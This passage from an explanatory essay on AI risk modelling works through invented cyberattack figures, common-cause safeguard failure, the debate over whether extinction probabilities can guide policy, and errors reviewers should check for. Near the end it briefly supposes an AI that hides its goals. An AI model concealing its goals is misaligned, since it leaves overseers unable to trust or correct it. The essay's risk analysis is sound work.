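Now suppose each of these 60 successes pays for 20 more attempts the following year. Attempts rise from 3,000 to 4,200, break-ins rise to 168, and the loss rises from $120 million to $216 million. If only 10 per cent of targets were unpatched, criminals would earn much less to reinvest, and the loss would rise only from $15 million to about $16 million. In both cases the AI model stays the same from one year to the next.

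This calculation avoids the ban on loops by treating each year separately, so that one year's successes influence the next year's attempts and no arrow leads back in time. An analyst can do the same in a Bayesian network, but each added period requires more estimates. Analysts can also simulate many attackers and defenders reacting to one another. Or they can keep a simple risk model and update it often, although participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

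Chin suggests different techniques for risks that involve feedback loops, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system and the people and devices that control them. For a slow process such as a state's declining need for its citizens, a diagram of the loop with a few indicators to watch would probably be more useful than a probability that nobody could defend.

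### Comparing measures on the model, the attackers and the defences

Halving any one factor in the formula halves the loss, so the formula alone is no reason to prefer safer AI models to better policing or patching. The choice depends on how much a given amount of money can change each factor, and on the values of the other factors. The table compares four hypothetical measures, starting from the 120 break-ins that the AI model causes.

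| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss prevented if responders keep up | Loss prevented if they can handle only 80 break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer denies the AI model to half of the attackers | $10 million | $25 million | $85 million |
| Police deter a third of all attempts | $10 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Companies cut the unpatched share from 40% to 30% | $5 million | $15 million | $60 million |
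| New staff allow responders to handle 120 break-ins | $4 million | Nothing | $60 million |

If responders can keep up with the break-ins, patching is the best value, preventing $3 of losses per dollar, and hiring more responders is a waste. If they can handle only 80 break-ins, hiring is the best value, preventing $15 of losses per dollar compared with $12 for patching. The ranking depends on how busy the responders are, a social condition that no test of the AI model would reveal. An official who doesn't know this could reasonably choose patching, since it ranks first in one case and second in the other.

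When responders keep up, the developer's measure prevents less than half of the loss, because attackers who lose access go back to working without AI. These attackers account for half of the original attempts and cause 10 break-ins, while those who still have the AI model cause 60. An analyst who halved the loss would therefore estimate that the measure prevents $30 million in losses instead of $25 million. The benefit also ends once criminals can download an equally capable model, whereas patches for known flaws stay useful whichever model the attackers use.

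Savings from separate measures also cannot simply be added together. When responders are overwhelmed, patching alone or hiring alone prevents $60 million of the $120 million loss, but doing both prevents only $75 million. Patching reduces the number of break-ins to 90, and the larger response team still fails to contain a quarter of those, which leaves a loss of $45 million. An official who has already paid for one measure should therefore recalculate the value of the next.

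### When safeguards fail together

Overworked staff may both patch late and respond slowly. Ignoring this kind of common-cause failure can make a system look much safer than it is.

Suppose that each of two safeguards fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 per cent of the time. But suppose that one year in five is a crisis, perhaps because of a staff shortage. Each safeguard fails 2.5 per cent of the time in normal years and 40 per cent of the time in a crisis. The average for each is still 10 per cent:

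0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%.

Even if the failures are unrelated within each kind of year, the chance that both fail is

0.8 × (2.5%)² + 0.2 × (40%)² = 3.25%.

The probability of joint failure is more than three times the figure calculated by assuming independence, and more than 98 per cent of joint failures happen in crisis years. An organisation that studied only normal years would estimate this probability at 1 in 1,600.

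Once one safeguard has failed, the chance that it is a crisis year rises from 20 to 80 per cent, which raises the chance that the other safeguard fails from 10 to 32.5 per cent. A hospital that finds its patches far behind schedule should therefore check its response team the same day.

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance of total failure from 3.25 to 1.28 per cent. Adding one that failed 10 per cent of the time in every year, crisis or not, would lower it to 0.325 per cent. Both have the same average failure rate, but total failure is about four times as likely with the first. When choosing a new safeguard, an organisation should therefore ask how well it would work when the existing ones are most likely to fail.

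Dependence also changes the expected loss. In the second row of the first table, 40 per cent of targets are unpatched and responders fail to contain 25 per cent of attacks. Suppose that one year in five is a crisis year, and that these figures are averages over normal and crisis years. The unpatched share is 30 per cent in normal years and 80 per cent in crisis years, and the share of attacks that responders fail to contain is 12.5 per cent in normal years and 75 per cent in crisis years. The average yearly loss is then $90 million instead of $60 million, and the loss in a crisis year is $360 million. A company that saved only enough for an average year could not cover a crisis year.

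### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. They can point to similar past events, as car insurers do, use a reliable theory, or rely on personal judgement. Estimates of the danger from large asteroids use the first two, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among skilled forecasters, although the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

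A forecaster's good record on other questions cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she does worse than someone who always gives the true probability. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom should explain its reasons to the public, and that a guess is not enough.

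Estimates from 2026 are no closer together. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also describes a project whose AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5 per cent. The forecasters considered a smaller disaster over a longer period, so the two estimates are further apart than they look.

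The objection is strong against single figures for extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend it to all forecasts. They wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that being quantitative about forecasts is generally good. A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal was similarly sceptical of talk about the probability of doom, and called for careful scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe and of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims. A published risk model makes that scrutiny easier, because a critic can dispute the 40 per cent figure for unpatched targets without disputing the whole conclusion.

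Using ranges avoids some of the false precision. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one number at a time across its plausible range. If the analyst starts from the loss of $60 million, varying technical success from 8 to 12 per cent gives losses of $48 million to $72 million. Varying the unpatched share from 10 to 40 per cent gives $15 million to $60 million, and varying the failure to contain attacks from 25 to 50 per cent gives $60 million to $120 million. In this example, finding out how often responders fail to contain attacks would reduce the uncertainty more than another test of the AI model.

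Some decisions need only a rough probability. Hiring more responders costs $4 million and prevents $60 million of losses if responders would otherwise be overwhelmed, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 1 in 15. Two experts who put the chance at 10 and 60 per cent should therefore both support hiring. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of losses and still rank the same measures in the same order. Agreement on the ranking is useful evidence if the models rest on different assumptions, but much weaker evidence if they share a mistake.

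Uncertainty doesn't justify doing nothing either. Aryeh Englander argued in a comment on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. He did accept Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments adopt policies compatible with a range of risk estimates. Better backups clearly fit that recommendation, but a worldwide halt to AI development is a harder case because its value depends heavily on the disputed probability.

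The most serious remaining problem is validation. Flood insurers can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, which the estimates are meant to help prevent. Researchers can still test parts of a risk model, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novices with one step of an attack. Harford notes that smaller losses are observable and might indicate something about larger ones. This inference works best if the large disaster would be a bigger version of the small ones. Records of phishing losses may help to predict a very bad year for phishing, but they are weak evidence about the risk from an AI that hides its goals.

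Estimates of this kind can therefore help a government divide a cybersecurity budget, if it looks at the ranges, but they cannot establish that the chance of extinction is 1 per cent and not 10. A policymaker can still ask how high that chance would have to be for a particular precaution to be worth taking, and defend the answer in public as a judgement.

### Errors to look for in a risk model

A reviewer can begin by checking which years the data cover. The cyber study by Murray and colleagues relied largely on figures from the previous two or three years, to establish what crime looked like before attackers made much use of AI. Those figures reflect the patching, policing and ransom payments of that period. A forecast that triples the number of attacks but leaves all of these unchanged assumes that social conditions will stay the same. The reviewer should ask for at least one estimate in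 which defenders adapt and one in which they are overwhelmed.

Counting a safeguard twice understates the risk. Suppose the 5 per cent technical success in the invented example came from attacks on ordinary companies, many of which had already patched their computers. Multiplying by the unpatched share would then count patching again, and the true loss before the AI model would be $25 million, not the calculated $10 million. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues leave out any step whose ways of failing are already part of an earlier one. The reviewer can ask where each percentage came from and which safeguards were working when it was measured.

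Analysts often assume that risk factors are independent without writing that assumption down. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45, so analysts have a practical reason to ignore the connections. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models ignore them, and the assumption of independence is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The reviewer should look for a single event that would weaken several safeguards at once, such as a staff shortage or the failure of a shared supplier, and ask for a separate estimate of its effects.

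A capability score is not a measure of risk, though it is tempting to use it as one because it is often the most precise number available. An AI model that solves twice as many test tasks does not necessarily cause twice the harm, and the tasks may have little to do with the attack. For example, the cyber study used its two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI on phishing, although neither tests the ability to deceive people.

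A score can also mislead because of what the new model is compared with. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies often compare a new model with earlier AI models, which can gradually make a growing danger seem normal, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings. If each of five successive models adds 20 per cent to the expected loss, each may look acceptable compared with the one before, but the expected loss ends up about 2.5 times as high as it was at the start. The reviewer should check that the report also compares the new model with a world without AI.
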